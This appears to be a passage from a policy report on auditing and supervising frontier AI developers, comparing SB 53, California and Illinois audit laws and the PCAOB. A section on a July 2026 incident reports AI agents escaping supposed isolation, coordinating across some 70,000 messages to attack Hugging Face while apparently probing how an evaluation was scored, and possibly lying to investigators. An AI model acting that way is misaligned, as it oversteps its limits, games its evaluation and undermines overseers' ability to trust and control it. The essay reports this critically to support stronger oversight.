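The main objection to these laws is that they reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will spend 500 hours attacking a model's safeguards before its release, while another promises "appropriate" testing. If both arrange 400 hours, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. The first developer then has a reason to replace the number with vaguer wording in the next version of its framework.

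Larger fines could make this worse. If the first developer thinks it has a 10% chance of missing its target and paying the maximum penalty, the promise has an expected cost of $100,000 under SB 53. If the maximum were $300 million, the expected cost would be $30 million, and the developer might well delete the promise. A legislature that raises penalties should therefore also decide what frameworks must contain.

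It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has already made frameworks vaguer. Less than two months after the Act took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the company gave other reasons, mainly competition. OpenAI wrote its disputed table in April 2025, months before Newsom signed the Act, so the ambiguity was not a response to the Act. The wording still gave OpenAI a defence that a clearer table would not have.

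Supporters can reply, with some justification, that publication exposes a weak framework. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card within days, and Stelling and her colleagues could score twelve frameworks, because the documents were public. SB 53 also requires a company to justify material changes, so it can't legally hide a weaker version for long.

But exposure only helps if somebody can impose consequences on the company. Most of those twelve frameworks scored poorly even though they were public. A customer choosing a model for writing software may never read the framework, and is unlikely to be the one harmed if a different user makes a weapon. Publication also works better against broken promises than weak ones. A journalist can report that a company missed its 500 hours, but has much less to report if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

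The deadline for publishing changes is another weakness. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a modified framework and does not expressly require it to wait until then to rely on the change. A company could apparently relax a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework at the end of the month. Requiring publication before a change takes effect would fix this with little added burden.

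The stronger reply is that a statute can set minimum content. SB 53 does this only weakly, because a company can address all ten topics without committing itself to much. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described its minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The European code requires more, and New York's department could use its rulemaking power to ask for more disclosure. Singer and colleagues write that California still faces choices, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

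A law can set minimum content for a framework without choosing every test. It could require a developer to say, for each threshold, which result counts as crossing it, what safeguards then apply, every condition on those safeguards, and what happens if the test is inconclusive. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to say before its February 2026 release whether a High cybersecurity model needed long-range autonomy before the safeguards applied, and what it would do without a reliable test for autonomy. OpenAI could still have chosen the more lenient answer, but the public would have seen that choice before the model was released.

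Legislators could also tell courts to interpret ambiguous commitments against the developer that wrote them, as courts sometimes do with standard contracts. Companies would then have a reason to write clearly, because unclear wording could bind them to more than a precise promise would. This rule would do little about promises that are clear but weak, such as a commitment to "consider" outside testing, so the law would also have to set minimum content for the commitments.

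These requirements could discourage a developer from promising anything beyond the minimum. To reduce that risk, a law could let the developer mark some goals as experimental and, for those goals, penalise it only for misreporting its progress. The law would still need penalties for missing the required minimum, and someone outside the company would have to check whether the developer had met it.

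## Who checks the AI developers, and who checks the checkers

An English law firm answers to the SRA, which answers to the LSB. In an AI version of this arrangement, a developer would answer to an auditor or verification body, which would answer to a public commission. The last two layers barely exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessors work from public information, and that those who see more do so under individually negotiated contracts. No American state has yet approved an auditor of frontier developers, and California's legislature considered creating a commission but dropped the idea in the summer of 2026.

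An auditor is also a poor match for the SRA, which can investigate or close a firm without being asked. An auditor reports on a client that hired it and cannot order the client to do anything. It is more like the outside accountants who check law firms' client accounts each year. PM Law gave the SRA an accountant's report that now appears not to have been genuine, so it matters who delivers a report as well as who writes it.

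### California's register of auditors

Governor Newsom of California signed two Acts on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

An early, more ambitious version of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. If somebody sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise.

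By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards for auditors to apply. One would cover the legal minimum, and the other would require "demonstrable outcomes" well above it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final Act has neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. Instead, the agency must consult working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

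The Chamber's objection had merit, but the agency will need the same knowledge the commission would have needed. Limiting the commission to frontier models would have answered the objection better.

The Act gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and methods. They may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of factors such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. The designation is a title, and SB 813 would not stop an auditor that lost it from working.

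AB 1405 has a stronger sanction. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that state law requires, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Auditors cannot assess their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject at the developer in the past 12 months.

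But the Act does not expressly require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of the Act's rules on reports and independence, and the California Board of Accountancy will investigate complaints about them. Two public bodies will therefore oversee people doing the same work and may judge that work differently.

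Legislators also weakened a safeguard that, in an earlier version, barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final Act bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply to the developer as soon as they finish.

The biggest gap is that neither Act requires developers to be audited. If a developer commissions an audit, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give it a report but does not require anyone to send the state a copy. Designated organizations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance, but do not have to report what they found. A developer could apparently hire two auditors, publish the more favorable report and withhold the other.

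Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That seems early, since California's criteria are not due until 2028 and its register not until 2029. She also called the Acts a first step, which is more convincing because a later law that made audits compulsory could use the register.

### Illinois's yearly audit and the White House accord

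Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

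Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need. They report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework, and they assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

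The officials who enforce the Act will therefore start from a version of the report that the developer has edited. There are good reasons to keep some details from the public, such as how to get around a safeguard, but those reasons are much weaker for a public body, which can receive the details in confidence. It would be safer for the auditor to send the full report directly to the state.

The audit's result also depends on what the developer has promised. A developer whose framework commits it to very little could do very little and still receive an excellent report.

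The White House accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In practice, each company can choose its auditor and decide what to show them, and nobody can penalise it for choosing badly.

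Trump also said he would appoint somebody to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the body that inspects America's auditors, so he knows how such a system works. He would still need a law to make a company comply with the accord.

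In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would give an overseer more power. The bill would require large developers to hire a licensed verification organization twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these organizations, read their results, refer breaches to the Attorney General, and suspend or revoke their licences.

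| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can see | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | What the developer agrees to show, with any material gaps stated in the report | The developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer in full, the state and the public in redacted form |
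| White House accord | The company, in practice | The company, in practice | What the company agrees to show | Whoever the company chooses |
| Federal draft bill | The developer, from licensed organizations | The developer | Unredacted materials, staff and records | The federal center |

In all four schemes the auditor depends on the developer for its next contract. The bans on paying for a good result help only a little, because an auditor may still lose a client if it writes a harsh report. Anthropic has proposed pooled funding for evaluators as one way to reduce this dependence. Developers could pay into a common fund and a public body could assign the auditors, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. Illinois already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering its Act, so it could raise the money by extending that charge.

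### What an audit can conclude

An audit can range from a week of testing to a long inspection with access to every record. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system, while at the higher levels they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

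Suppose a developer claims that its staff never use a new model until they have tested it for dangerous capabilities. The third column below shows roughly what an auditor could conclude about that claim at each level.

| Level | How the auditor works | What it could conclude about the claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies mostly on what the company provides | The tested model behaves as the company reported, and the company's account is consistent | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
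| AAL-2 | Sees more internal information and relies less on the company's statements | Internal records and staff support the claim, if the records are complete | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted and covers all relevant systems and processes | Separate evidence, such as records of computing use, also supports the claim | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does not depend on the company's honesty | The company has not hidden any breach that matters | Not yet feasible |

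The SRA's 2025 investigation of PM Law shows why the assurance levels would be useful. The investigation ended with no concerns, and a formal level would have shown the SRA's managers that this conclusion depended on the firm's honesty.

Even a good audit at AAL-2 could miss deliberate deception by the developer. Illinois's new Act gives auditors broad access but does not set an assurance level, so one auditor may examine far more than another, and both may sign a statement that the developer has "substantially complied".

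Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including the testing company UL Solutions and the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. One contributor works for Fathom, which sponsored SB 813. However, the paper also says that the two highest levels are beyond anyone's present ability, which goes against its contributors' commercial interest.

### The board that inspects accountants

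Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Accounting firms used to review each other. The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to report. About a month later, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by a rival firm, Deloitte. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

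The board is a private non-profit body, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so the audit firms cannot cut off its funding. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick individual audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work. The board can fine a firm, bar an individual or cancel a firm's registration.

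The PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections, and in 39% in 2024. The board selects many of the riskier audits, so these percentages overstate the problem in audits generally, and a poor audit does not mean that the company's financial statements were wrong. Still, an overseer that read only the firms' own reports on their quality would have missed most of these failures. The LSB relied heavily on the SRA's reports on its own performance.

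But after more than 20 years of inspections, the failure rate was still high enough to worry the board. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG, one of the four biggest firms, $50 million, partly because it had used confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. People KPMG hired from the PCAOB had brought the information with them. An AI auditor's secret tests would be just as valuable to a developer, so California's decision to shorten the ban on moving between auditors and developers looks unwise.

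The PCAOB's independence also depends on politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's budget rules kept the proposal out of the final law. The SEC's chairman then asked the PCAOB's chair to resign, and the SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, about 9% less than the year before. An AI board on the same model would be just as exposed to a president who wanted lighter regulation. A fee set by statute would protect the board's income better than a yearly budget that political appointees approve.

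The PCAOB also had a large, well-established auditing profession to inspect, with written standards and exams. AI auditors have little of this. The Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups told California that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". These groups have an interest in delaying compulsory audits, but Brundage and colleagues, who want audits soon, also say the ecosystem has to grow quickly. An inspecting body that started work early could help write the standards, but it might have nobody to inspect at first.

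### The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The inquiry that followed is the best recent example of outsiders examining a serious failure at a developer. The research organisation METR studied the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

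METR evidently had access to much confidential material, but OpenAI supplied the work's computing credits, worth about $400,000, for free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators planned to spend two days and took six. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the messages. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

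Ten people working full time could have read all 70,000 messages in about six weeks, at two minutes each. That is too slow when other agents may be about to do the same thing, and the agents' private reasoning would take much longer to read. A better method would be to have a model from another company do the first reading and have people check a random sample. One person could check 1,000 messages in about a week.

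Jenner & Block's review of the SRA traced the regulator's mistakes over PM Law to particular staff decisions, whereas METR's published work concentrated on what the agents did. An equivalent review of OpenAI would also have to establish who approved how the evaluation was isolated, what warnings they had, and why nobody stopped the agents sooner.

The SRA paid for the Jenner & Block review and OpenAI supplied the credits for METR's review, so neither review was fully independent of its subject. Carson McDowell's review of Axiom Ince was more independent because the LSB commissioned it.

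The reviews differed most in what could happen afterwards. None of these reviewers could order changes, but after Carson McDowell reported, the LSB gave the SRA legally binding directions and a deadline. METR had no equivalent body to report to. OpenAI itself decided which recommendations to accept, when to restart its paused training, and when its new safeguards were good enough. The California Attorney General's investigation may eventually lead to a penalty under SB 53, but that would punish a past breach without redesigning OpenAI's controls.

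### Money and specialists

California's agency may not have much money for the job. In August 2025 it estimated that an earlier version of the auditors' register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, including a website, staff, complaints and the coordination of enforcement, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate is only a rough guide because the final version has a later start date and different duties.

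The register is for auditors of all kinds of AI systems, and fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and had to cover the whole estimated cost, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small non-profit that specialises in biological risks might not. The state would probably do better to subsidise the register than to lose its most expert applicants.

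The PCAOB's budget is at least 36 times the agency's estimated yearly spending, though the PCAOB also inspects far more firms. The cost of examining one serious incident is a closer comparison. Computing alone for the Hugging Face inquiry, at $400,000, would have used 4% to 8% of the agency's estimated yearly spending. Next time, the developer may not offer free credits, or a regulator may not want to accept them.

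Europe has more specialists. On 1 June 2026 the EU set up a panel of 60 independent scientific experts to advise on general-purpose AI. The panel can issue a formal alert about a model that poses a concrete risk across the Union, which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on policy and research funding instead of supervising models.

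The UK's AI Security Institute is well funded, at about £66 million a year in 2025, and has technical staff. But it is a research body with no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. Illinois, by contrast, will have some powers but very few examiners, at least at first.

Headcounts and budgets are poor measures of whether staff can do the work, as the example of the SRA's forensic team shows. Before an AI regulator relies on its auditors' reports, it could test its own staff by giving them a past report with a few serious faults added and counting how many they find. The test would cost little, and if staff found few of the faults, the legislature would learn that the regulator needed better people before it needed more powers.

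### Where the comparison with the professions breaks down

The legal profession has thousands of firms, so its regulator can learn from common problems and close a bad firm without depriving the public of lawyers. There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers. Closing one could disrupt hospitals, banks and government departments that use its models, which would make a regulator reluctant to act. However, a regulator can examine every developer because there are so few.

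The small number of large AI developers is a bigger problem for private auditors. If eight developers hired four auditing firms, and each firm had two clients, an auditor that upset one client could lose half its income. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one, although even Andersen found it hard to resist pressure from Enron.

Professional regulators can also act against individuals. A solicitor who steals client money can lose the right to practise anywhere in England and Wales. AI executives need no licence, so one who conceals a dangerous test result can join another developer. Licensing every researcher would be excessive, since most do not decide which safeguards to use. British banking has a narrower model, under which named senior managers have been personally accountable for particular parts of a bank since 2016, and regulators can fine them or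 ban them from the industry. A similar rule could cover the few people at each developer who approve safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's accurate conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. If an auditor signs a yearly report in March and the developer releases new models in April, July and October, the public could have no audit of any of them until the following March. They recommend continuous automated checks, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and conclusions that expire when the facts behind them change. Illinois could start by requiring each report to state which changes would invalidate it.

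The hardest difference between AI and these professions is the harm a failure could cause. The LSB issued its first directions after Axiom Ince collapsed, and Congress created the PCAOB after Enron did. Both collapses were terrible for the victims, but a compensation fund could return some of the money, and people could improve the rules afterwards. An engineered pandemic might allow neither, so an overseer of AI developers needs the power to act on a warning, such as a failed test, before anyone is harmed.

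### The case for government supervisors

The government could instead supervise developers directly. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the government should do the checking at first because an independent market for private assurance does not yet exist. Approved private assurers could gradually take over, but the government would keep the power to act if they failed.

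Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for stronger oversight than private reports. In June 2026 he compared frontier models to aircraft and said that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, though he would let a qualified third party do the testing. Companies rarely ask for a regulator with this power, but a large developer may also be able to afford compliance more easily than a new competitor could.

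Government inspectors who supervised developers directly would not fear losing a client, as private auditors do. They could also use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a private auditor may never see. They could stop a release, which an auditor can only criticise.

The United States has used this kind of power informally. According to ARI, the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026, and it persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A government can act quickly this way, but without published rules, companies cannot prepare and the government can easily favour its friends. Clementi had the same worry when he wanted lawyers to stay independent of ministers.

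The cost would be manageable. If the government assigned 15 specialists to each of twelve developers and spent $400,000 a year on each specialist to compete with private salaries, the annual total would be $72 million, about a fifth of the PCAOB's budget. Recruitment is the greater obstacle, because public pay scales rarely allow such salaries and there may not be 180 suitable people willing to leave the industry.

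Amodei's aviation comparison also shows how oversight can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because it was short of staff and expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FSA's supervision of Northern Rock failed too, although the FSA was a public regulator with strong powers and supervised the bank directly, not through a professional body.

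Even so, the case for starting with government supervisors is stronger for frontier AI than for law or accountancy. AI has no established profession of auditors whose experience a government would waste by doing the work itself, and it has few enough developers for one team to know them all. Private auditors could still do specialised tests under contract to the supervisor. The supervisor would choose them, pay them from a levy on developers and receive their full reports. Developers would then have no say in who examined them, and an auditor's next contract would depend on the supervisor's opinion of its work.
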